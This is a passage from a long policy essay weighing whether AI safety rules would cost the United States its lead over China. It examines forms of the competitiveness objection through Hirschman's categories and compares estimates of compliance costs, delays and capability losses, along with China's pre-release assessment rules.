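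China offers a similar example. In September 2024 the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in the Taipei Times that China was ahead of the United States in setting standards for how people may create and use AI, although export controls had hampered its progress on the technology. She cited its 2022 rules requiring labels on deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people) and its interim rules requiring safety tests for generative AI. Some of those tests check that a model's answers fit socialist values, so she was recommending China's method of regulating more than the content of its rules. In these cases the power to make rules came from a large market and a willingness to legislate.

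Leadership may still help a government persuade others. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, promoted the Carolina Principles, under which governments would rely on existing laws and write new ones only where AI creates a truly new problem. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* says Reuters reported that China had signed up, though China had not confirmed it. If the report is right, the leading country got its main rival to accept its approach. But that approach was to write fewer rules, and a country that declines to write testing rules has none for others to adopt. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked governments at the same meeting to set up safety testing.

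Khosla's argument about products is stronger. He imagines the winner exporting AI doctors, teachers and entertainers at almost no cost, and a chatbot that millions of people in other countries consult every day could shape their political beliefs without any law. Open-weight models weaken the point somewhat, because a company that downloads a Chinese model can retrain it, though many users would not bother. This influence is a real harm, but it belongs in the estimate of B, the harm of losing the lead, rather than in an argument about who writes the law.

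### The burden falls on newcomers

The newcomer form of the objection is that compliance costs drive out small developers and leave the market to incumbents, or to foreign models that the rule does not cover. Sacks used it on 30 November 2026, after Amodei called for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single step of arithmetic, and the number used in training is a common measure of a model's size. Leading frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times the threshold.

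He has a point about the figure of 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and developers typically get perhaps a third of that in training. At that rate, 10^25 operations take around 8 million chip-hours, which cost about $17 million at $2 an hour. A frontier run a hundred times larger would cost $1.7 billion. If compliance cost either developer $3 million, that would be 18 percent of the smaller training bill and less than 0.2 percent of the larger one. A company that can spend $17 million on a training run is not a hobbyist, but compliance would still be a noticeable expense for it.

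This objection assumes that the cost of compliance is fixed. Legislators can simply raise the threshold, or add a minimum revenue as some American laws do, and keep the duties for every company above it. Sacks's complaint about a threshold of 10^25 is therefore not a reason to oppose the same law with a threshold of 10^27.

In June 2024, Andreessen Horowitz put forward a version of the objection that a threshold does not answer. SB 1047 applied to newly trained models only if the training cost more than $100 million, which few start-ups could have spent. Yet the firm predicted in an open letter, quoted by Fortune, that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a chilling effect on small businesses downstream. This is plausible because start-ups often build on open-weight models from much larger companies. If a developer might be liable for what strangers do with a model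 it can't recall, its safest course is not to publish the model. Start-ups would then lose access to free models even though the law didn't apply to them. Wiener accused the firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" about the bill.

Chinese developers could supply what is missing, and to some extent they already do. In July 2026 Sacks said that the start-up Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor had both taken Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, and trained it further on their own data, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He defended the practice and said that treating Chinese open models as products of stolen intellectual property, as some critics wanted, would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

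A rule that discourages American companies from publishing weights gives rise to a competitiveness objection about China because it sends start-ups to Chinese models, which helps a foreign rival. A rule against Chinese models does not raise that objection. It takes away a cheap input, but it sends the start-ups back to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

This form of the objection would fail entirely against a law if small developers fell below the law's threshold and large ones kept publishing models as capable as before. It is strongest against liability for open-weight models and weakest against a rule that requires only the richest companies to publish a safety framework.

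### Disclosure and outside access expose secrets

Some objectors worry less about the cost of testing than about the disclosure it involves. They argue that a developer who publishes safety reports and admits outside evaluators gives away secrets while its rivals reveal nothing. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* (July 2025), Google warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill the development of AI in Europe and harm its competitiveness. Google also acknowledged that the final code came closer to supporting innovation than the first version had.

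This form of the objection depends on the cost premise, because it holds only if disclosure does the developer real harm. A rival trying to build a better model needs to know about training data, methods and model design. Safety frameworks contain little of this, and developers can usually remove commercial secrets before publication. Google's statement gave no example of a secret that the code would reveal.

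Rivals also have better sources of information than safety reports. DeepSeek matched o1 although OpenAI had published little about its methods. Anyone with an account can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. A redacted safety report adds very little to what a released product reveals. The objection would be refuted if the published documents turned out to contain only what a competitor could learn by using the model.

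Giving outsiders access to models raises a more serious security concern. Evaluators who work with an unreleased model may see things that customers never will, and each additional organisation with access gives thieves another target. Anthropic has committed to giving such access, which suggests that it thinks the risk is manageable, though it set its own terms. A law could reduce the risk by requiring evaluators to work on the developer's premises and report confidentially to the regulator. Some test results should stay confidential regardless of competition, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would also be useful to people planning an attack.

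Safety advocates make the reverse argument, that strict security rules would help the United States by stopping theft. Krishnan is sceptical because, he writes, American developers already spend heavily to protect weights worth billions of dollars, and Chinese progress does not seem to depend on espionage so far. If he is right, better security would slow Chinese developers less than advocates hope, and the exposure objection is weaker for the same reason. Anyone who thinks theft is central to Chinese progress should take both arguments seriously.

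### A light rule is the first step to a heavy one

Someone can accept that a proposed rule is cheap and still oppose it because they expect it to lead to an expensive one. Krishnan made this case in late 2025, in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued that safety rules would not make America lose to China. Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points, including that there is a regulatory ratchet, a tendency for rules to tighten and never loosen. His examples were financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the attacks of September 2001, and the US Food and Drug Administration. In each case, he said, sensible guardrails created an apparatus that then expanded.

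The classicist F. M. Cornford mocked this kind of reasoning in *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), a satire on university politics. His "Principle of the Wedge" is that you should not act justly now, in case people expect you to act still more justly later. The joke is that anyone who uses the principle has already admitted that the present step is right. Krishnan's version is better because he is worried about what other people will do with the apparatus after it exists, and a legislator who votes for a light rule cannot bind the next legislature.

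Still, his examples do not quite support the worry. Congress tightened financial rules after a banking collapse, and aviation security after hijackers had killed nearly 3,000 people. In both cases it would probably have acted even if the earlier rules had been lighter. The major American drug approval laws of 1938 and 1962 likewise followed a poisonous medicine and the thalidomide scandal. If disasters produce heavy rules, a light rule that prevents a disaster could make a heavy rule less likely.

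AI policy has both loosened and tightened so far. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, Beijing dropped its blanket licensing plan, and California passed a lighter disclosure law after SB 1047 failed. In the other direction, Amodei has called for a legal duty to give outside evaluators access, the kind of step Krishnan predicts.

One reply is that legislators can judge each step separately, passing a reporting law this year and rejecting a licensing law next year. Krishnan ends up near this position. He asks people to say which rule they mean and why, instead of being for or against safety rules in general, and he has some sympathy for whistleblower protections and tests before release. But the first step can change the later decision. A new agency has staff who may lobby for more powers, and companies that have paid to comply may want their smaller competitors to do so too.

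A rough calculation can include the risk that a light rule leads to a heavy one. Suppose the light rule costs 1 and prevents harm worth 3, while the heavy rule would do net damage of 20. If the light rule raises the chance of the heavy one from 10 to 15 percent, it adds an expected cost of 1 and is still worth having. If it raises the chance to 25 percent, the added cost is 3 and the rule does more harm than good. This form of the objection relies on the cost premise, but places the cost in the future, so anyone who raises it should estimate the change in probability. The objection would be wrong about AI if light rules stayed light, or lapsed, about as often as they became heavier. A legislature that shares the fear can write an expiry date into the law, so that the rule ends unless a later vote renews it.

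### Hirschman's three arguments against reform

Most of these forms are much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to civil rights, wider voting and the welfare state, first in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and then in the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction: Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy* (1991). He noticed that opponents seldom attacked a popular aim directly. They accepted it, sincerely or not, and attacked the measure, as Johnson did when he accepted "some guardrails" and warned about China. Hirschman sorted the attacks into three:

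- perversity, when the measure will bring about the opposite of what its supporters want
- futility, when the measure will change nothing important
- jeopardy, when the measure may be good in itself but will endanger something valuable that society has already achieved

Direct strengthening is purely a perversity argument, since critics claim that a control meant to hold China back would push it forward. The newcomer form is also a perversity argument when the rule was meant to restrain powerful companies and would end up protecting them. "Someone else will build it anyway" is a futility argument. Relocation is partly a futility argument, because the same work would go on somewhere else, and partly a jeopardy argument, because the country would lose an industry it had. The rule-setting and exposure forms are jeopardy arguments about losing influence abroad and commercial secrets, respectively.

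The objection "we will be overtaken" can be a jeopardy argument or a perversity argument, depending on the speaker's reasons. It is a jeopardy argument if the fear is that America will lose power, and a perversity argument if the fear is that a careless rival will build more dangerous systems, so that a safety measure leaves everyone less safe. The difference affects how persuasive the objection is. Hirschman thought that pointing to a reform's costs was less convincing when the costs and benefits were of very different kinds, and that the jeopardy argument gained force by weighing one piece of progress against another. Safety and national power are hard to compare in that way. A speaker who argues that the measure reduces safety avoids this problem, because both sides of the comparison are about safety, but has to show that the rival would be more careless.

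The first-step form does not fit any of Hirschman's three theses, because it objects to a later measure that the present one might lead to, and the present one may be neither harmful nor useless. Hirschman knew the argument and quoted Cornford's principle in his book.

His scheme does not include rivals, either. In his examples, a reform harms the society that adopts it through the reactions of that society's own citizens. An objection about competitiveness depends on an outsider whom the measure does not bind, so a treaty could answer it, whereas no treaty would have answered a critic who thought that welfare payments made people poor.

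Hirschman also observed that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to combine, since a measure can't easily have both no effect and a disastrous one, and that different critics therefore tend to make them. The AI versions are easier to combine, because a pause could fail to stop anyone from building a system and still change who builds it first. But the claim that China gets American chips anyway, through smugglers, is in tension with the claim that a shortage of them is forcing it to make its own, since smuggled chips reduce that pressure.

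Putting an argument into one of these categories does not refute it. The law professor Cass Sunstein, in The New York Review of Books, read Hirschman as showing that such objections are mechanical, exaggerated and often wrong, which leaves room for some to be right. Soon after the book came out, Hirschman advised reformers in The American Prospect to take the three arguments seriously, because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. He also warned reformers about their own habits, such as claiming that all good things go together. Abiri comes close to this when he argues that oversight and speed do not conflict. A supporter of testing laws would do better to admit that the laws have some drawbacks and explain why they are still worthwhile.

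Hirschman also criticized reformers for predicting disaster if people rejected their proposals. His example was the case for aid to poor countries after the Second World War, when reformers warned that without the money these countries would be "lost" to the Soviet Union. They used fear of a rival to argue for doing more, as supporters of chip controls do today.

None of the eight forms depends mainly on the remedy premise, even though several have easy remedies, such as a higher threshold, confidential reports or an expiry date.

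| Form | Premise it leans on most | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| We will be overtaken | Closeness | The measure's delay is much shorter than the lead |
| Someone else will build it anyway | Asymmetry | Rivals hold back too, or could not build it for years |
| The measure strengthens the rival directly | Asymmetry | The rival is weaker than it would have been without the measure |
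| Developers and talent will move abroad | Asymmetry | Developers who move are still bound, or they stay and keep hiring |
| Whoever leads sets the world's rules | Stakes | Leading developers follow rules made by places that do not lead |
| The burden falls on newcomers | Cost | The law exempts small developers, and large ones keep publishing open-weight models |
| Disclosure and outside access expose secrets | Cost | Rivals learn nothing from the disclosures that the product does not already reveal |
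| A light rule is the first step to a heavy one | Cost, in the future | Light rules stay light or lapse about as often as they grow |

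## What safety measures cost the developers they bind

The cost premise covers several kinds of burden. A testing law or a company commitment can cost a developer in four ways:

- direct spending on testers, auditors, lawyers and paperwork
- delay, when a finished model has to wait for tests or approval
- organisational friction, the time that researchers and managers lose to meetings, sign-offs and caution
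- lost capability or usefulness, when a safeguard makes the model worse at something customers want

Analysts have made many estimates of direct spending, but most are forecasts and few use what companies paid. Developers have measured some capability losses on tests. Hardly anyone has published figures for delay or friction, although these most directly affect which developer is ahead.

### Alexander's one or two percent

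The best-known estimate of what safety testing costs is in Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which covers the testing that laws like California's and New York's call for. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and Alexander guessed that their yearly budgets were $5 million and $15 million. He estimated that a developer would spend $25 million to do the work itself, because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend between $25 billion and $75 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as training.

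People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1 percent of training costs. He then added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If rules add 2 percent to the cost of a training run, American developers can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times. Alexander also thinks a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of the lead in compute, going from 10 to 9.8 shortens it by a little under 1 percent, or three to six days. If he is wrong by a factor of ten, a possibility he considers, the rules would shorten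 the lead by 15 to 30 days.

The weak point is that he converts every cost into dollars and then into compute. This is fine for salaries, but a company that must hold a model back for a month loses that month, however much money it has. His figure of 1 percent is supposed to include delay, and it rests on the impressions of some people he asked.

In December 2023, before the EU settled its AI Act, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance in more detail. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, based its estimate on the most demanding draft under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it estimated €362,500 for five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, €101,162 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documents and quality management. The total of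 about €824,000 is 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build such a model. For a model a hundred times larger, the total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent. The share falls because the paperwork costs the same for any model and the analysts assumed that each tenfold increase in compute makes internal testing only a third longer.

On that assumption, the internal tests of the largest model take 5.3 months. The Future Society's estimate includes the testers' salaries for those months but assigns no monetary value to the time, so it would be the same whether or not testing delayed release. If the tests began when training ended and release had to wait for them, the company would lose most of the seven-month lead that Mahmood gave American models. If the testers worked on early versions during training, it might lose none of that lead.

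### A share of what?

Both of these estimates are percentages of the cost of building a single model, but developers spend most of their research money on other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 9.6 percent of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, training data generation and models that were never released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), disclosed their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took an estimated 22.6 percent of it at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Zhipu.

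The table applies Alexander's $25 million for testing to each company.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Final training runs | $25 million as a share of final runs | $25 million as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 78% | 18% |
| Zhipu AI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 94% | 12% |

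Testing is paid for from the same budget as experiments, so its effect on a developer's lead is better measured as a share of all research spending. For OpenAI that share is about half a percent, even using spending from 2024, before budgets grew. The figures cover only compute, so adding researchers' salaries would make the shares smaller still. Measuring against research spending also casts doubt on Alexander's estimate of training cost. If a $25 billion run were 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute, the total would be $260 billion, or 52 times what it spent in 2024. He was probably thinking of more than one final run, or guessing high. His conclusion still holds, because a burden of 0.5 percent would not change who is ahead either.

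The two smaller companies, by contrast, would need more than a tenth of their research compute budgets for a full testing programme, which is a good reason for the revenue thresholds in the American laws.

The final run is a small part of the budget, but that does not reduce the effect of a delay in the same way. The run comes last, so a wait at that point delays the results of everything the other 90 percent paid for.

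### The 17 percent and the €400,000

Opponents of regulation often quote much larger figures from Europe, saying that complying with the AI Act could take up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI project, or up to €400,000 for a company. Both figures date from 2021 and concern the first draft of the Act, which had no rules for general-purpose models, so neither can be used to estimate a frontier developer's costs.

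The 17 percent figure for the cost of the EU's AI Act comes from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out with two consultancies for the European Commission. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, used it to claim that the Act would add 17 percent to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer et al., 2021). Its estimate covered only high-risk systems, such as software that assesses students or helps decide who gets into a school, and the study assumed that these were 10 percent of all AI systems. Even for these systems, the full 17 percent applied only to a company that had been doing none of what the law would require, and most companies already do some of it, such as checking that their systems are accurate. Spread over all AI spending, the cost comes to 1.7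 percent, and the real figure would be lower because of what companies did anyway.

The €400,000 figure comes from the Center's own *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, where Mueller gave it as the most that a typical small or mid-sized company would pay if it deployed a high-risk system. The CEPS study had put the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls what it makes, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. CEPS supposed that the Center had added €330,000 and €71,400, which gives €401,400. A company pays for the set-up once, however many products it sells, and pays nothing for it if it already has such a system.

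According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it "misleading" to include the cost of a quality system, since most companies that make AI already have one, while Mueller stood by his figure. The two sides may have been thinking of different companies. A medical device maker will have had a quality system for years, but a ten-person company selling recruitment software may not have one.

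In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson criticised these numbers, though people sometimes credit the pair with them. They worked through the costs for individual organisations that build or use AI systems. They pointed out that the Commission's own impact assessment left out some costs that the outside study had included, and that the Center had missed this difference.

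Later papers have dropped some of the qualifications on these estimates. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites "as much as" €400,000 and 17 percent to explain why companies might look for loopholes, and still limits the figures to some or affected systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives a figure of up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense, without limiting it to high-risk systems. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) applies the 17 percent to compliance assessments alone, which are one part of the work, and cites Haataja and Bryson for a cost of €7,500 per system. The total for the whole economy is also still cited. In March 2026, four and a half years after the correction, Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, published an article titled *€31bn cost on Europe's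 Innovators*. She put the initial cost for a firm of 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year.

A cost of 17 percent of investment may be about right for a small manufacturer of regulated machines, but it would be a mistake to apply that percentage to a frontier developer. The Future Society estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 required an investment of €457 million, 17 percent of which is €78 million. When it added up the costs of staff, evaluators and documents, the total was about €1 million.

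### Guessing the hours

Governments usually estimate the burden of a rule in hours of work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) compared some official estimates with answers from the language models ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. He told each model to act as a compliance officer and asked how many hours it would take to comply with a rule.

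| Rule | Official estimate, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: assessing privacy risks | 120 hours | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| California: automated decisions about consumers | 240 to 360 hours | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |
| Federal proposal: quarterly reports on the largest models | 333 hours | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that officials tend to underestimate the hours that paperwork takes, but he also called all the estimates "heroic", which is the better description. Nobody knows the true number of hours, so he was comparing one guess with another. The three models' estimates for the federal rule differ by a factor of four, and ChatGPT's is below the official figure. A model's answer may also reflect online complaints about paperwork more than the time it takes.

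The official figure of 333 hours is also uncertain. Rinehart got it by dividing the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 total hours a year by 15, but the department expected the rule to cover anywhere from zero to 15 companies. If it covered five, the average would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's figure. Trade associations told the department that 5,000 was far too low. Official estimates have been wrong in both directions. When Congress's auditors reviewed 200 of them in 2018, they found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

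These costs matter little to the largest developers. The 1,140 hours that Claude estimated would cost about $115,000 at $101 an hour, the rate California's economists assumed for a lawyer. Rinehart's total of $210 billion over ten years for the rule on automated decisions comes from multiplying a consultant's rates by 52,326 businesses.

A rule can be expensive for the economy without affecting which company trains the best model. Alexander similarly distinguishes between rules for companies that train AI and rules for people who apply it. He thinks Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would make schools, hospitals and employers assess the AI systems they use for discrimination every year, could do real damage in the contest with China, because it burdens the people who apply AI and he expects China's best chance to be in applications. A competitiveness objection based on paperwork is therefore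 stronger against that act than against a testing law for five or six rich companies.

### Delay and friction

Krishnan argues in Strange Loop Canon that Alexander's figure of 1 or 2 percent would be right only if a company could keep its safety work separate from everything else, which he says no organisation can. People have to coordinate, which slows each round of experiments, and he thinks speed of iteration matters most. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. He says the strain on the business is far greater than 2.5 percent, though they presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

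This is plausible, but Krishnan does not measure the strain, and Facebook's lawyers deal with privacy, antitrust, advertising and employment law worldwide, which is much more work than a safety framework and some incident reports. Krishnan and Alexander also disagree less than they seem to. Alexander's contacts told him that the total cost would be ten times the direct cost of testing, so he already accepts that friction and delay make up most of it. They disagree about whether ten is a large enough multiplier.

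On Alexander's assumptions, a tenfold lead in compute is worth 12 to 24 months, so losing one month is equivalent to paying 10 to 21 percent more for training. To set a developer back a month, the indirect costs would therefore have to be at least a hundred times the cost of the tests. That is possible, but it is a strong claim to make about a few documents and a team of evaluators.

Friction also accumulates over time, while a fixed delay does not. Suppose a law adds a month of testing before each release, while the researchers carry on with the next model. The company stays one month behind where it would have been, even five years later. If the law instead slows all research by 5 percent, the company falls 0.6 months behind in the first year and 3 months behind over five years. The loss from friction equals the one-month delay after 20 months and keeps growing. If Krishnan is right about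 speed, his worry about friction is the more serious one, even if the slowdown is too small for anyone to notice in a given week.

A delay can also grow if it stops a developer from using a new model to build the next one. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so this is a practical concern. A rule that applies only to public release avoids the problem but doesn't cover what the model might do inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would cover internal use too. Auditors would see model internals, training processes, and records of compute allocation and internal decisions. They would also interview staff and return after major changes. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers this kind of access. But interviews and repeated reviews take up the time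 of the people Krishnan is worried about, and Alexander's second 1 percent is only a guess at what that would cost.

Other industries offer examples for both sides. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite a study which found that the average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation, a number Alexander would like. They also cite some that support Krishnan:

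- Before a major federal project, agencies have to write an environmental impact statement. One costs between $250,000 and $2 million to prepare, and the average statement took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years.
- After Europe's data protection law came into force, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared.
- Requirements for quality control add an estimated 23 percent to the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent to the cost of steel.

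Impact statements are the clearest example of how a document that is cheap to produce can be a very expensive requirement, because the project has to wait for it. The laws in California and New York require developers to publish and report, but not to wait for an agency's permission. A licensing law would be much more like an impact statement requirement, so the objection about delay would be much stronger against it.

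Developers already have the records that could settle the argument between Alexander and Krishnan. For each model, they know when training ended, when the safety tests ended and when the release was otherwise ready. Those dates would show whether testing ever delayed a release. Their computing logs would show whether the time between experiments grew after a law took effect, and a survey of researchers could measure how many hours a week they spend on compliance. Krishnan would be right if experiments slowed by several percent at companies above a law's threshold but not at similar companies below it, and Alexander would be right if the only change was a bigger budget for the testing team.

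Outsiders can see release dates, but these are poor evidence of how much safety measures slow developers, because companies time their releases to suit marketing and to answer competitors. So few companies are above the thresholds that any comparison would also be rough. A developer that dislikes a law has a reason to report a slowdown, so a regulator would need the raw logs rather than a summary. Until someone gets those logs, it is reasonable to believe the slowdown is anywhere from near zero to a few percent a year. The claim that testing laws will cripple American developers would require a much larger slowdown.

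### Lost capability

A safeguard can also make the product worse. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, because it could not recall the open-weight model later. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about hacking by autonomous AI. Moonshot measured the resulting loss with its own test, in which models try to exploit real flaws in software. Constantin's news report *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the scores.

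| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of hacking tasks that its model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and put it behind DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten. That is a real sacrifice for a company whose customers include people who look for security flaws in order to fix them. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gains it had made since Kimi K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

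General ability does not seem to have declined much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Measuring exactly how much the cuts reduced coding ability would require running that test on both versions of the model.

The case is less encouraging for safety than for competitiveness. In the break-even condition, q was small because the model stayed near the top, but r was probably small too. A criminal with a model that solves 81 percent of such tasks is not much worse off than one with a model that solves 90.5 percent, and could retrain the open weights on hacking material. A deeper cut in hacking ability would have done more good but might have made the model less competitive.

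Developers who keep their weights secret can add a filter around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations for attempts to get help with weapons. In early 2025 it reported that these classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. A version from January 2026 added about 1 percent to compute and refused about one request in 2,000. These figures are the company's own and cover only chemical and biological weapons, which few customers ask about. A filter for cyberattacks must block more legitimate work or let more attacks through, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Even so, the added compute fell by more than nine-tenths in a year, which suggests that a safeguard's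 initial compute overhead is a poor guide to its later overhead.

Some safety work makes a model more useful. On a stress test by Moonshot, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 percent for Kimi K3 to 8.3 percent for K3.1 Pro, an improvement customers would want with or without a law. Krishnan thinks a lot of AI safety is "just good old fashioned engineering work" of this sort. He is arguing against new rules, but his point also implies that the rules would cost developers less, since they would do such work anyway.

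### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they usually disagree about regulation, agree that AI will make compliance cheaper. AI systems could run safety tests on other systems, look for security holes, write legally required reports and track rule changes. Marino and Lane go further and argue that human compliance staff will not keep up with AI systems that change constantly, so software will have to do the checking. They describe one program that inspects a system for violations and another that repairs them.

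There is some evidence that models can do the legal part. Marino, Hunter and colleagues had a model write 120 extracts from the technical documents of invented high-risk systems, and asked legal experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each system was to comply with a given article of the AI Act. They then gave the same task to ten language models, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert on all but 7 of the extracts. The experts agreed only moderately with one another. OpenAI's o3 mini was lenient in a way that would worry a regulator, giving a higher rating than the median expert in 54 percent of cases and a lower one in less than 2 percent. These models are from 2025 and newer ones will presumably do better, but judging a short invented extract is much easier than auditing a company.

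Automation would reduce direct spending most, which is already the smallest of the four costs for a large developer. It could also shorten delays caused by slow human tests. It can't shorten a waiting period set by law. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that a developer must hold back the weights of its best model for six months so that others can prepare. Some tests, such as those in which human experts try to misuse a model, also need people.

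The saving could matter much more to small companies, and O'Keefe and Frazier propose a way to guarantee it. A legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect only when a government official finds that an affordable automated tool exists. In their example, the tool would have to tell whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent, and cost at most $10,000 per model. Such a rule would answer the objection about newcomers fairly well, but they admit that dangerous models may arrive before the tool does. They also point out that someone could use the same tool to train a model to be good at making pathogens.

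### What environmental rules did

Environmental regulation has a much longer record than AI regulation, so economists have been able to study its actual effects as well as the feared ones. Jaffe and colleagues attribute the small effects in their survey partly to low compliance costs, about 2 percent of total costs for the average industry. They also note that other rich countries had rules nearly as strict, and that multinational companies tended to build modern plants wherever they went. Without those two conditions, the same 2 percent might have mattered more.

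Early forecasts can also be too high. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an analysis which found that the estimated cost of complying with the Clean Power Plan, President Barack Obama's rule for power stations, had fallen well below the first forecasts, largely because renewable energy had become cheaper. The plan never took effect, so its actual cost is unknown. The running cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell in a similar way, except that a developer can lower that cost by its own work.

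Later researchers found a less comforting result: air-quality rules lowered productivity by 4.8 percent at plants in certain counties, a loss that an average over the whole economy would have hidden. That average is not the relevant measure for AI, because the few companies that a testing law binds are also the ones that decide which country leads. If such a law slowed them as much as the air-quality rules slowed those plants, they would lose a little over half a month of progress each year. But the factories had to buy equipment and change how they burned fuel, whereas a developer can publish a safety framework without changing how it trains a model.

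## Whether rivals face comparable rules

When Biden signed the order in October 2023 that Sacks complained about, China already had the stricter rule on paper. Since August of that year, a Chinese company had needed a government security assessment before it could launch a chatbot capable of shaping public opinion. The American order required safety reports but no approval.

The Chinese assessment mostly checks what a chatbot says about politics and other sensitive subjects. Passing the assessment takes a developer time but does little to stop the model from helping someone plan a biological attack. How comparable the two countries' rules are therefore depends on whether we look at the delay they cause or the danger they reduce.

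### What Chinese developers must do before release

China regulates AI one application at a time. These are the main rules that apply when a company launches a product.

| Rules on | In force since | Duty before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and videos people see | March 2022 | Security assessment and registration of the algorithm, if the service can shape public opinion |
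| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | The same |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | The same, with a stricter assessment |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | No approval, but the product must attach visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data |

Companies register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Zhang (2024) attributes the rules mainly to the government's fear of losing control over public discussion. In April 2018, for example, Chinese app stores temporarily removed the news app Toutiao for circulating inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed an algorithm that chose videos by users' tastes and popularity. The authorities made the company add human oversight to align the content with socialist values.

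The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft required a security assessment for every generative AI product offered to the public. The final version, issued in July, requires one only for services that can shape public opinion, and it exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. It also replaced a duty to ensure that training data were accurate with a duty to take effective steps to improve them.

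As Abiri noted, Beijing dropped this blanket licensing requirement. The remaining requirement was still substantial, because almost any popular chatbot can shape opinion. Zhang calls it a licensing requirement and says that no other country had one at the time. Lawyers she cites found the assessment more demanding than earlier ones for online services. They also found it slow, which fits the half-year wait for Baidu's Ernie Bot.

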